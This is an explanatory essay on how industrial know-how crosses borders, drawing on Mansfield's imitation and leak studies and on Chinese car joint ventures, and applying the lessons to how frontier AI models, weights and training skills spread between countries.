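# Commercial technology transfer and the spread of frontier AI across borders

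## How a technology crosses a border

Technology transfer is the movement of productive knowledge from people who have it to people who do not, usually between firms and often between countries. Most countries industrialised partly by importing methods developed elsewhere. Today a few companies, the leading ones American, build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. Once they can build such a system, how soon can firms in other countries do it too? AI has no long record of such transfers, but the car, railway and chip industries do. Their techniques crossed borders for decades through contracts and hiring, and economists have measured some of the delays. Whether AI will spread with similar delays depends first on what has to be transferred.

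### Products, drawings, machines and skill

A country can import finished cars, buy the drawings and specifications, buy the presses and robots used on the assembly line, or have its engineers learn to develop and make cars themselves. Finished products, documents, equipment and people's know-how cross borders at very different speeds, and a country that gets one of them does not automatically get the others.

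Products cross borders more easily than other forms of technology. Hoekman, Maskus and Saggi (2004), in *Transfer of Technology to Developing Countries*, note that local firms can learn from imports by taking them apart, and that imported machinery raises the output of the firms that install it. They report that in 2001 middle-income and low-income countries bought about 30% of rich countries' high-technology exports but supplied only about 3% of rich countries' royalty income, the money firms pay to use someone else's technology. The comparison is crude because firms that imitate a technology without paying for it don't appear in the royalty figures.

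Know-how is the hardest part of a technology to move, and the usual explanation goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, giving the example of a cyclist who keeps balance without being able to say how. People acquire this tacit knowledge by practice, and documents do not fully convey it. Polanyi thought it was widespread in industry. Beira's *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (2026) collects the relevant passages, including one in which Polanyi says that even making cloth and steel depends on know-how that nobody can fully specify.

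In 1874, in one of Japan's first attempts at modern ironmaking, the Ministry of Industries decided to build a works at Kamaishi. It appointed German engineers and imported two 25-ton furnaces, overruling local experts who had advised starting small and learning by doing. The plant shut down within 196 days, mainly because the coke was poor. A merchant named Tanaka Chōbei then took over the works and went back to furnaces of five or six tons. His people needed 22 months and 49 trial runs to adapt the process to local conditions. The ministry had bought the design, the equipment and the time of foreign experts, but it didn't know how to make iron at Kamaishi with the materials available there. No German manual could have contained that knowledge, because nobody had yet made iron under those conditions.

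Written instructions help, but only readers who already have some of the skill can follow them properly, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues about technical work in general. Passing on the rest of the skill costs money. The economist David Teece put the cost of transfer at 2% to 59% of total project cost across 27 projects, according to Kogut and Zander's *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (2003). The cost fell with each repeated transfer and was lower for more experienced recipients. Older technologies also cost less to transfer, and Kogut and Zander think this is because more of the knowledge had been written down by then.

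Tacit knowledge also protects the leader. War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* argues that rising complexity has made imitation harder over the past century. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, whereas China, when the paper was written, was struggling to match American jet fighters. Two weapons are weak evidence of a trend, but the argument is a reason not to assume that faster communications let countries catch up faster.

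### What the receiver already knows

The recipient's competence, which affected the transfer costs Teece measured, has also been studied in its own right. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Their evidence starts with individuals. Students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood what programming concepts were for.

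Firms build absorptive capacity, the ability to use knowledge from outside the firm, largely as a by-product of their own research, and also by manufacturing. Research spending therefore produces discoveries and also helps the firm use those made elsewhere. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more the firm's own research matters.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can buy this ability by hiring only up to a point, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and newcomers learn it only by working there. They cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff became fully effective, especially in product and process development. In the extreme case, which they call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice which developments matter until catching up is too expensive to be worthwhile.

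If this is right, how soon others can reproduce a technology depends on who they are. A laboratory that already trains large models can read a rival's paper and test the idea within days, while a ministry that has a budget but no such laboratory may gain nothing from the same paper.

### Three commercial channels

Firms pass technology across borders on commercial terms mainly through joint ventures, licences and staff moves. The owner of the technology agrees to the first two.

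A joint venture is a company owned by two or more firms, here usually one foreign and one local. The foreign firm brings designs, equipment and engineers who know how to use them. The local firm brings workers, local contacts and, often most important, access to the market. Leading firms often agree to a joint venture because they have no better option. Saggi's survey *Trade, foreign direct investment, and international technology transfer* observes that local policy often rules out a wholly owned subsidiary, which leaves the foreign firm to choose between a joint venture and a licence. The local partner benefits because its people work every day beside experienced colleagues, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge.

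The foreign firm can protect itself by sending older technology. Hoekman and colleagues cite studies in which multinationals gave newer technology to wholly owned subsidiaries than to joint ventures or licensees. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has published a similar warning that multinationals pushed into joint ventures may hold back their most important technologies.

A licence is a contract that lets one firm use another's designs, patents or know-how, usually for payment. The owner earns money in a market that it cannot or does not want to enter, without building a factory there. Governments have sometimes promoted licensing. After the Second World War, Japan restricted foreign investment and encouraged foreign firms to license to Japanese ones.

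The buyer of a technology license has trouble judging its worth because the seller cannot fully describe the knowledge before the sale without giving it away. The licensee may also become a competitor. Hoekman and colleagues report that owners who fear copying, or expect technical staff to defect, may license only lagging technology, or nothing.

Kogut and Zander tested what else determines whether a firm keeps a transfer in-house. They sent questionnaires to engineers who knew the history of major Swedish innovations and got answers on 35 of them. Firms had transferred the manufacture of these products abroad 82 times: 41 times to wholly owned subsidiaries, 26 to licensees, 12 to joint ventures and three under other contracts. Kogut and Zander scored each technology on how well documents captured it, how easily new workers could learn it and how complex its manufacture was. Firms were more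 likely to keep a transfer in-house when the technology was less codified, harder to teach or more complex.

Kogut and Zander found that firms tend to transfer know-how that is hard to write down to their own subsidiaries, and they attribute this more to cost than to fear of theft. Colleagues in one firm share habits and vocabulary, so know-how costs less to pass between them than to strangers. The sample was small, Kogut and Zander had no data on how capable the recipients were, and the relationship weakened when they counted joint ventures together with subsidiaries. A study of Spanish technology contracts, summarised by the business school IESE, found a similar pattern: affiliated companies were more likely than unrelated ones to trade know-how, though this did not hold for patents. A follower that relies on licences should therefore expect to receive mostly what the leader has written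 down.

In a staff move, an engineer leaves the leader for a job with the follower, or goes home after years of working abroad. The engineer gains pay or position. The new employer gets knowledge without paying its full price, which economists call a spillover. The old employer usually gains nothing, and nobody asks its permission. The law gives it limited help because trade-secret protection does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes in discussing AI. The potential number of such moves in AI is large. The same paper reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China.

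Hoekman and colleagues suggest that people move from multinationals to local firms more readily when the local firms are not too far behind technically. Absorptive capacity matters here too, so staff moves work best as a channel for the followers that need them least. Saggi's survey does not settle whether local firms learn more from joint ventures or from licences.

### The parts of a frontier AI system

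A frontier AI system has five main ingredients. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The training code and methods are the software and procedures that produced the weights. The data include text that anyone can collect from the public web and material that the developer paid people to write or gathered from its own users. The other two ingredients are the chips, which supply the compute (computing power), and staff with experience building such systems.

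| Ingredient | Can it travel as a file? | Needed to run an existing model? | Needed to build the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | Useful as a starting point |
| Training code and written methods | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data | Yes, if the holder shares or loses it | No | Yes |
| Chips | No | Yes, in modest numbers | Yes, in very large numbers |
| Experienced staff | No | A few | Yes |

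The difference between what can be copied as a file and what cannot already shapes the contest between the United States and China. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories cannot easily acquire the newest training chips but can download and build on American models trained on those chips. The same polemical paper argues that the abilities users notice come largely from post-training, the refinement that follows a model's first long training run. If so, the private data and unwritten judgement used in post-training matter more than the size of the first run would suggest, and they are the ingredients least likely to be published online.

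A weights file has no good counterpart in the older industries. It resembles a machine that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and it works much the same wherever suitable chips are available. Tanaka had to relearn ironmaking at Kamaishi, but an engineer can install a copy of a model without learning how to train one. The file contains no record of the failed runs, the discarded data or the reasons behind many small decisions, so its holder can use the model but does not gain the know-how that produced it.

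### Using, running and building

Access to frontier AI can mean using a model, running one, or being able to build one. A person or firm uses a model when it sends requests to a service that someone else operates. It runs a model when it has a copy of the weights and operates that copy on chips it controls. It is able to build when it can train the next model at a similar level by itself.

When customers use a model through a hosted service, the host keeps control of it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, limit it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things to a copy once somebody has downloaded the weights. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through such a service. A rival can still acquire some of a closed model's capabilities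 by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves, instead of only using it as a service. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the benefits: users can inspect the model, adapt it to neglected languages or specialist work, keep sensitive data on their own premises and operate without an internet connection. Countries can also share a model without releasing its weights to everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied countries share a jointly trained model either through direct service access or by sending the weights to one licensed body in each country, which would run the model for local users.

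Diffusion is any spread of a technology to new users, firms or countries. Proliferation is the narrower case in which others gain the ability to build, hold or run a frontier model independently of its developer. If a million people in another country subscribe to an American chatbot, the technology has diffused but not proliferated. Proliferation occurs when even one copy of the weights is on a server there outside the developer's control, even if nobody in that country could have trained the model.

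Evidence from older industries applies mainly to building AI models, which still takes chips, staff and practice. It applies much less to running them, since a model file can cross a border in an afternoon. Most governments cannot realistically aim to build frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) judges frontier training out of reach for states without frontier capability. It recommends cheaper options, such as licensed access, national versions of open-weight models, and testing skills at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year, so that the state can at least judge what it is getting. No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that a state already has, but the developers may decide not to release the next generation.

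## How fast know-how leaked between industrial firms

The best-known measurements of how long industrial know-how stayed private come from Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, who collected data from American firms from around 1960 until the 1980s. He and his colleagues measured how long it took for rivals to learn what a firm was developing, for rivals to release their own version, and for most of an industry to adopt the new technology. These delays range from about a year to more than a decade and are measured from different starting points, so applying a figure for one to another can be badly misleading.

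### When rivals find out

Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. At that rate, rivals would typically learn of a three-year development project by about its midpoint. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

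According to Eden, Levitas and Martinez, information leaks from a firm when rivals examine and copy its products, when it has contact with suppliers and customers, and when its skilled staff change employers. Outsiders cannot acquire a firm's tacit knowledge just by watching it, so a rival that knows about a technology may still be some way from having it.

### When rivals can make it

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured the cost and time of legally copying 48 new products. Mansfield calls this the first empirical study of the subject in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They picked firms more or less at random from the major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies of the American Northeast, then picked products the same way from those the firms had recently introduced. Rivals had already copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed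 estimates from the innovating firm.

They defined imitation cost as everything the copier spent up to and including launch: applied research, specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factory and equipment, the start-up of manufacturing and marketing, and the cost of inventing around any patent. Imitation time ran from the start of the copier's applied research to the day its product went on sale. They measured the innovator's time the same way.

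On average, copying a product cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. But for about half of the products, the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90%, and for about half, the time ratio was below 40% or above 100%. Products that were cheaper to copy also tended to be quicker to copy.

The time ratio compares how long the innovator and the copier each take to develop a product, so it doesn't give the gap between their launch dates. If an innovator needed five years, a copier at the average ratio of 0.70 needs three and a half. A copier that starts on the day of the innovator's launch will launch three and a half years later, but one that heard of the project and started two years before the launch will be only 18 months behind. A forecast that uses the ratio therefore also needs an assumption about when the follower starts, and the evidence on leaks suggests that many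 rivals knew enough to start early.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. The copies were no better than the originals, so higher quality doesn't explain the expense. Mansfield found that in a substantial share of these cases the innovator had a technical edge over its rivals in that field, often because of know-how gained from highly specialised experience developing and making related products. Patents do not disclose such know-how, and outsiders have little access to it for some time. A rival could take the product apart and still have to pay for much of the same learning, as the ironmakers at Kamaishi did.

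Firms still innovate even though copying usually saves a third of the cost. Sometimes another barrier, such as a well-known brand, keeps copiers out. More often, at least in this sample, the innovators expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

Patents gave less protection than people commonly assume. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition competitors could otherwise often work out quickly and cheaply, compared with about 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. Firms believed patents had delayed the first copier by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent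 would have made copying easier, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) studied how firms hold on to the returns from research. They ask what protects an innovator where patents don't, and they point to earlier evidence on the value of a head start and of production experience. Mansfield and his colleagues found that a rival was more likely to enter the market within four years when copying was cheap relative to inventing.

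All of these figures depend on what firms told researchers. A company knows when it launched its own product, but it has to guess when its rivals heard about a decision and what a copy that nobody has yet made would cost. Even well-informed managers disagree. When 50 Japanese and 75 American firms compared the two countries' speed in developing new products and processes in 1985, the Japanese firms put Japan's advantage at about 18%, and the American firms put it at about 6%. Some of the patent questions asked whether a firm would have introduced a product without a patent, and Mansfield himself advised caution with the answers to these hypothetical questions. His respondents were also mostly large American companies whose competitors had laboratories of their own. A firm in a country without such laboratories would probably have taken longer to copy the same products.

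### What citations show

Researchers can avoid asking managers by looking at who cites whom. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, examined papers published between 1981 and 1999: about 2.4 million from 110 leading American universities and 230,000 from the 200 American firms that spent most on research. For each pair of groups, they calculated the chance that a later paper cites an earlier one and fitted a curve of this form:

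*p*(*L*) = α · e^(−β₁*L*) · (1 − e^(−β₂*L*))

Here *L* is the number of years between the two papers, and α sets the general level of citation. The β₁ term describes how papers fall out of use as they age, and the β₂ term describes how a new paper gradually becomes known. The chance of citation rises and then falls, peaking at about 1/β₁ years when β₂ is small. Adams and colleagues measure speed by this peak, which is the most common lag.

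The most common lag before one firm cited another was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for patents. It was about 3.0 years when firms cited university papers and about 1.8 years when they cited their own papers. The average lag is roughly twice the most common one because some citations come very late, which puts the average between firms at more than six years for papers and more than nine for patents. Adams and colleagues think that science may spread faster because scientists win credit by publishing first, though they allow for other explanations.

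Citations are an imperfect record of learning. Patent examiners and lawyers add many of the references in patents, so the inventor may never have read the earlier work. Measuring delay by the peak is also imperfect, because 1/β₁ depends on how fast citations fade and hardly at all on how fast people hear of new work. A field whose old results stay useful for long will look slow even if everybody reads new papers the week they appear. Still, the method does not rely on managers' guesses, and it also produces delays of years between publication and typical use.

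The same science took about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest. It reached drugs, electrical equipment and communications quickly, and metals and machinery slowly. Industries whose firms did more research had shorter lags, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict. Adams and colleagues also cite earlier work on American patents that found a citation lag of 4.6 to 5.3 years, and a longer one between countries.

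### What firms sent abroad

Mansfield and Romeo (1980), in *Technology Transfer to Overseas Subsidiaries by U.S.-Based Firms*, studied the technology that American companies passed to their foreign operations and how far it leaked to foreign competitors. Because companies can hold back their newest technology, Mansfield and Romeo looked at how old 65 technologies were when they were transferred. Among those sent to subsidiaries in developed countries, the share less than five years old rose from 27% in 1960–68 to 75% in 1969–78. They found no such rise for subsidiaries in developing countries.

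Technology that American firms licensed to foreign companies, or used with them in joint ventures, got no newer. Mansfield, Mettler and Packard (1980), in *Technology and Productivity in the United States*, note this because some observers feared that American companies were increasingly sharing their latest technology with foreigners. The 65 cases were divided between two periods and several channels, so some groups must have been small, and a modest change in licensing could easily have gone undetected. Technology transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries did get newer, and that change was statistically significant.

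New American products were also reaching foreign markets sooner. Of those introduced in the United States in 1945–50, firms launched 5.6% abroad within a year and 22% within five years. For products introduced in 1971–75, the shares were 38.7% and 64%. These figures measure only how soon products went on sale abroad, so they don't show how soon foreign firms could make them.

Firms' own plans show which technologies they preferred to keep at home. Mansfield and colleagues report how 23 firms expected, in 1974, to use the results of their research projects abroad during the first five years after launch:

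| Aim of the project | Foreign subsidiary | Exports | Licensing | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new product | 72% | 4% | 24% | 0% |
| Improved product | 69% | 9% | 23% | 0% |
| Entirely new process | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Improved process | 45% | 53% | 2% | 1% |

When the firms developed a new process, they mostly planned to export the goods it made and keep the process at home. One likely reason is that buyers can study a product once it is on sale, while a process can stay hidden inside the factory. Licensing helped spread products but played almost no part in spreading processes. Foreign partners in joint ventures could expect almost no technology from these firms in the first five years.

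Moving a technology takes time and money even when the owner is willing. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece 1977) defined the cost of transfer as the value of the resources needed to move a manufacturing technology successfully from plants in one country to plants in another. That cost ranged from 2% to 59% of the total in the projects it studied. A related study, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, reprinted 2008), used 20 international projects to estimate how cost changed with speed when companies built plants abroad around American technology, and found that faster projects cost more. Companies therefore choose part of the delay in a transfer, and a recipient with more money can shorten it.

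### When most of an industry uses it

In an early study Mansfield examined how twelve important innovations spread among the firms of four industries. He proposed a simple model in which the chance that a firm adopts a technique in the next period, if it has not done so already, depends on the share of firms already using it, on how profitable it is and on how much it costs to install. Statisticians call a chance of this kind a hazard rate. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is φ*p*, where *p* is the share of firms already using the technique and φ is larger for techniques that are more profitable and cheaper to install. The share then grows according to

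d*p*/d*t* = φ*p*(1 − *p*)

This produces an S-shaped adoption curve. Few firms adopt at the start because few others have shown that the technique works. Adoption is fastest when half of the firms use the technique, and the last firms adopt slowly. The time from 20% to 80% use is about 2.8/φ, so a φ of 0.35 a year gives about eight years. Mansfield found that the model fitted his data well.

The delays he measured were long, even among competitors in one country. On average, it took five to ten years for half of the major firms in an American industry to adopt an important technique. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to do so. Some of these techniques, such as continuous coal-mining machines and wide strip mills for steel, needed heavy investment, so a firm that knew all about them might still sensibly wait until its existing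 equipment wore out.

Mansfield and colleagues found limited evidence that adoption was speeding up. In Mansfield's data, the time from 20% to 80% adoption shrank by about 0.4% a year, which could easily have been chance. A study of 23 chemical processes found a clearer trend towards faster imitation. Being first with a technology did not guarantee its wide use, and the United States was slower than several other countries to adopt the basic oxygen process, a fast method of making steel. Mansfield also found that firms and countries that started late tended to replace their old methods more quickly once they began. Countries that spent heavily on research in an industry were relatively quick to start making its new products, even when others had invented them.

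*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. The paper used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and inferred when each country first adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve. The average includes poor countries with little industry and inventions from the age of steam, and the count starts at the invention itself, often years before a leading firm had a product to sell. The 45-year figure is therefore a better guide to how long the average country waits before people there use a new technology than to how long a capable competitor needs to catch up.

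## Joint ventures in the Chinese car industry

For about forty years, foreign companies could build cars in China only with a Chinese partner, and China expected them to share technology in return for access to its market. Economists call such a bargain quid pro quo. They know more about its results in cars than in most industries, largely because *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) compared the quality of nearly all the car models made in China from 2001 to 2014. The Chinese partners did learn from the ventures, but the learning took about ten years to show up in their own cars, and the part that came from co-owning a venture explains only a small share of their improvement.

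### Market access for technology

China's carmakers had long relied on foreign technology. First Auto Works (FAW) started with designs and equipment from the Soviet Union and its allies, and in the 1960s and 1970s Japanese and European firms helped Chinese firms develop commercial vehicles, according to the Hinrich Foundation (2025), which works on trade policy. In 1978 the whole industry made only 2,600 passenger cars, compared with 146,000 heavy trucks.

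That October General Motors sent a delegation to China, and its chief executive, Thomas Murphy, suggested a joint venture. The idea was new to his hosts. It quickly reached the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, who supported it. GM's board then vetoed the investment, and the company did not enter China until 1997.

American Motors, the maker of Jeeps, formed the first joint venture in 1983 with a state firm in Beijing, after four years of negotiation. Volkswagen followed in Shanghai in 1984, partly by luck. A Chinese minister had gone to Germany in 1978 to approach Daimler-Benz, noticed that most of the cars on the road were Volkswagens, and made an unplanned trip of some 500 km to visit Volkswagen instead. Bai and colleagues include these stories because the events suggest that nobody was matching partners by technical strength, which matters for their statistical analysis.

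The early ventures transferred very little technology. China taxed imported cars at 180% or 220%, depending on engine size, and taxed parts less. Foreign firms therefore shipped knockdown kits, which are complete sets of parts, for outdated models, and the ventures assembled them. No rule required the foreign partners to transfer anything more, and because competition was weak, they had no commercial reason to bring in better models. China gained some cars and some assembly work, but not the ability to develop a car.

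The government responded in 1994 with its first industrial policy for cars. It banned kit assembly, required ventures to set up research centres for product development, promoted the use of local parts and capped foreign ownership at 50%. Foreign shares in the four ventures formed before 1994 had ranged from 30% to 50%. After 1994 nearly all foreign partners took exactly half.

Bai and colleagues read the cap on foreign ownership as a compromise. An equal stake gave the Chinese side a say over product development and the choice of suppliers, while a smaller foreign stake might have discouraged foreign firms from bringing in recent models or from coming at all. The government wanted an industry that could compete abroad, but the Chinese partners were state-owned firms that cared more about hitting production and sales targets than about building technical skill. Chen and Tang, in *When China's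 Industrial Policy Works*, compare cars with high-speed rail, focusing on differences in how well the state coordinated its policies.

Many foreign firms formed ventures with two different partners and protected themselves by assigning each brand to only one of them. Volkswagen, for example, made the Passat with Shanghai's SAIC and the Jetta with FAW. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) notes that some foreign companies had reservations about transferring everything, and that transfer typically continued for years after a firm entered the market. In its model, a venture can sustain more transfer when the partners put more weight on future profits, and the paper suggests Volkswagen's venture with SAIC as an example.

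When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it had to stop demanding technology openly. The demands became implicit, and much of the pressure came through the cap on foreign ownership. In a 2018 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 21% of 434 companies reported pressure to transfer technology, and the share was 44% in aerospace. The first big exception to the cap in the car industry was the American electric-car maker Tesla, which China allowed to own its Shanghai factory outright. In 2022 the government lifted the cap altogether.

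Very few Chinese partners sold cars under their own names before 2000. In 2004 the government made local brands an explicit goal and supported them with tax incentives for research. SAIC launched its Roewe brand in 2006, 22 years after its venture with Volkswagen began. FAW launched Besturn the same year, 15 years after its own Volkswagen venture began. These gaps overstate how long the partners needed to learn, because a partner earning half the profits from a successful foreign model had little reason to hurry.

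### What the partners learned

Between April and June each year, the market research firm J.D. Power surveyed people in more than 50 Chinese cities who had recently bought a car. One questionnaire covered more than 200 possible faults in the first 90 days, from an engine that would not start to a broken cup holder. In another, owners rated about 100 features, such as how smoothly the gears changed. The 2014 survey had 18,884 respondents, about 110 per model. Bai and colleagues grouped the answers into 19 dimensions of quality, nine for faults and ten for satisfaction.

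The raw figures show local firms catching up fast. These are the average faults reported per 100 cars:

| Maker | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Local partners' own models | 485 | 123 |
| Local firms without a foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

The partners started well behind the other local firms and finished slightly ahead of them, but this is weak evidence that the policy worked. The early figures for local firms are based on a handful of models. All the partners were state-owned, while many of the other local firms were private, and the two groups might have improved at different speeds even without the policy. A before-and-after comparison isn't possible either, because the partners made no passenger cars of their own before the ventures.

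Bai and colleagues got round this by comparing each car's particular strengths with its overall quality. BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance built cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with FAW built cars that used little fuel. If the Chinese partners were learning from their ventures, Brilliance's own models should have had unusually good engines for their overall quality, and FAW's should have been unusually fuel-efficient for theirs.

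The calculation has two steps. The first removes from each score the model's overall quality that year, and also the average for that dimension among cars of the same class, such as small sedans or large SUVs. What remains is the model's relative strength, *S*. The second step pairs every local model with every joint-venture model on sale in the same year and estimates, in simplified form,

*S*(local) = α + β₀ · *S*(venture) + β₁ · *A* · *S*(venture) + ε

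where *A* is 1 if the local firm co-owns the venture and 0 if it does not. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more closely a partner's cars follow the strengths of its venture than other local cars do. There were 13,946 pairs of models, of which 723 linked a partner to its own venture.

The similarity was real but modest, and nearly all of it was between cars of the same class. When a venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some dimension (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between models), the partner's own models in that class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on the same dimension than other local firms' models did. The figure for two models from the same joint venture and class was 0.584. The similarity in strengths between the partner's cars and the venture's was therefore about 17% as strong as the similarity among the venture's own models.

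Bai and colleagues then tested other explanations, including the possibility that partners chose each other because they were already good at the same things. But the similarity appeared only for ventures formed before 2000, when most local firms had scarcely any experience of passenger cars and the government picked many of the partners for political reasons. The coefficient was 0.145 for those ventures and about zero for ventures formed after 2000.

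Household surveys showed no overlap in buyers that could explain the similarity between partners' cars. A shared image does not seem to explain it either. In consumer surveys, 74% of people knew that BMW and Brilliance were partners and only 7% knew about Peugeot Citroën and Changan, yet better-known partnerships did not produce more similar cars. The similarity was stronger when the two models came from the same province, but it was still substantial when they came from different ones.

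The timing matters most for a forecast. The partner's cars showed no sign of following the venture's strengths in ventures up to five years old or in those between five and ten, only in older ones. Those older ventures had mostly started before 2000, so age is hard to separate from the period in which a venture began. But Bai and colleagues also followed individual partnerships and found the same partner and venture cars growing more alike as the partnership aged.

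One check gave weaker support. Bai and colleagues randomly reassigned partners 300 times to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large as theirs. When they shuffled whole firms, this happened about 8% of the time, so the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Only ten or so partner firms had models of their own in the 2014 survey, which limits how certain the result can be. Errors in the surveys would tend to hide a real link, though, and the estimate rose when Bai and colleagues corrected for them.

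### How the knowledge moved

Hardly any of this learning came through patents. Chinese records list 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry between 2001 and 2019, and only 27 of them originated from a joint venture. The ventures therefore passed almost nothing on to local firms by contract. The records leave out deals in which a foreign parent licensed technology to its own venture, so they don't show how the ventures got their own technology.

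Workers who moved between firms carried knowledge with them. Bai and colleagues collected the job histories of 52,898 people in the Chinese car industry who had LinkedIn profiles, and found 617 who had moved from a joint venture to a local firm. Of these, 27.2% went to the venture's own Chinese partner, compared with the 9.3% expected if moves were random. The learning was stronger between firms that exchanged more staff. Bai and colleagues estimate that the partners' extra share of these moves accounts for 34% of the learning, and shared suppliers for another 14%. A partner's model and its venture's model had 12 suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for unconnected pairs.

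These shares are rough because LinkedIn covers only some workers, and firms that were already close may have exchanged more staff for that reason. About half of the learning remains unexplained. The partner's cars followed the venture's strengths more closely as the venture built up production, while the partner's own production made no difference. This suggests that the partners learned by watching the venture at work, which fits Polanyi's view that people pick up skill from those who already have it.

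### What the 8.3% leaves out

To turn similarity into an amount of improvement, Bai and colleagues assume that learning closes a fixed fraction, ρ, of the gap between a partner's cars and the venture's. If the partner's cars would otherwise have δ faults and the venture's cars have *Q*, the partner ends up with

*q* = δ + ρ(*Q* − δ)

The partners' own models had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001, while joint-venture models averaged 179 over the whole period. With ρ at 0.098, learning from the ventures removed (498 − 179) × 0.098 = 31 faults per 100 cars. The partners' models improved by 375 faults per 100 cars between 2001 and 2014, so the ventures account for 8.3% of the improvement.

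The 8.3% figure counts only what local partners gained beyond other local firms, so it is not the share of Chinese carmakers' learning that came from foreign ones. It leaves out gains to the whole industry, such as those from an engineer leaving Volkswagen's Shanghai venture for a private carmaker, or a parts maker learning to meet Volkswagen's standards and then selling to everybody. Bai and colleagues found signs that staff moves did help firms without a foreign partner. They say that the total benefit could be larger, and that their figures do not show what would have happened without the policy.

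The figure could also be too high. It takes a fraction estimated from particular strengths, such as good engines, and applies it to quality in general. Since the method first removes each car's overall quality, it cannot detect whether having a foreign partner led a firm to put less effort into quality overall.

The economist Sabrina Howell's 2018 study of Chinese fuel-economy rules found that joint ventures held their Chinese partners back. A firm can meet such rules either with better technology or by selling smaller, less powerful cars, so they are a useful test of what it has learned. Firms with foreign partners coped worse. One likely reason is that a state firm with a steady income from selling Volkswagens or Toyotas gains little by building a rival to them. Both studies can be right, because a partner could copy some of its venture's strengths and still put less effort into its own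 cars than it would have done alone.

### Joint ventures outside the car industry

*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) covers Chinese joint ventures in every manufacturing industry from 1998 to 2007. Foreign firms tended to choose partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative than average, as one would expect from Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared each partner's changes after forming a venture with those of similar firms that never formed one.

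The partners' productivity, measured as the output that their labour and capital do not explain, rose by 7.3% on average, and their patent applications rose by about 5%. Another method, which allows for ventures starting in different years, put the productivity gain at 15%. The partners had not been pulling ahead of the other firms before the ventures began, so the gain probably didn't just continue an earlier trend. The gain was larger when the foreign firm was American or British.

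Other firms in the same industry gained as well. Before 2002, each additional percentage point in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales was associated with about 0.9% higher productivity among the other Chinese firms in it. After China joined the WTO, the figure was about 1.5%. Jiang and colleagues think foreign firms transferred more once the rules protected them better, which fits poorly with the view that compulsion is what makes transfer happen. But WTO entry also changed much else, including tariffs.

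These gains came within a few years, while the partners in the car industry needed more than ten. Part of the difference arises because the gains were measured in productivity, which a firm can raise without making a better product. The mix of industries also explains part of it, since only about 7% of the ventures in 2002 made transport equipment of any kind, fewer than made textiles. State ownership probably matters too. Jiang and colleagues found smaller gains for partners in which the government held a larger stake, and every car partner in Bai and colleagues' data was a state firm.

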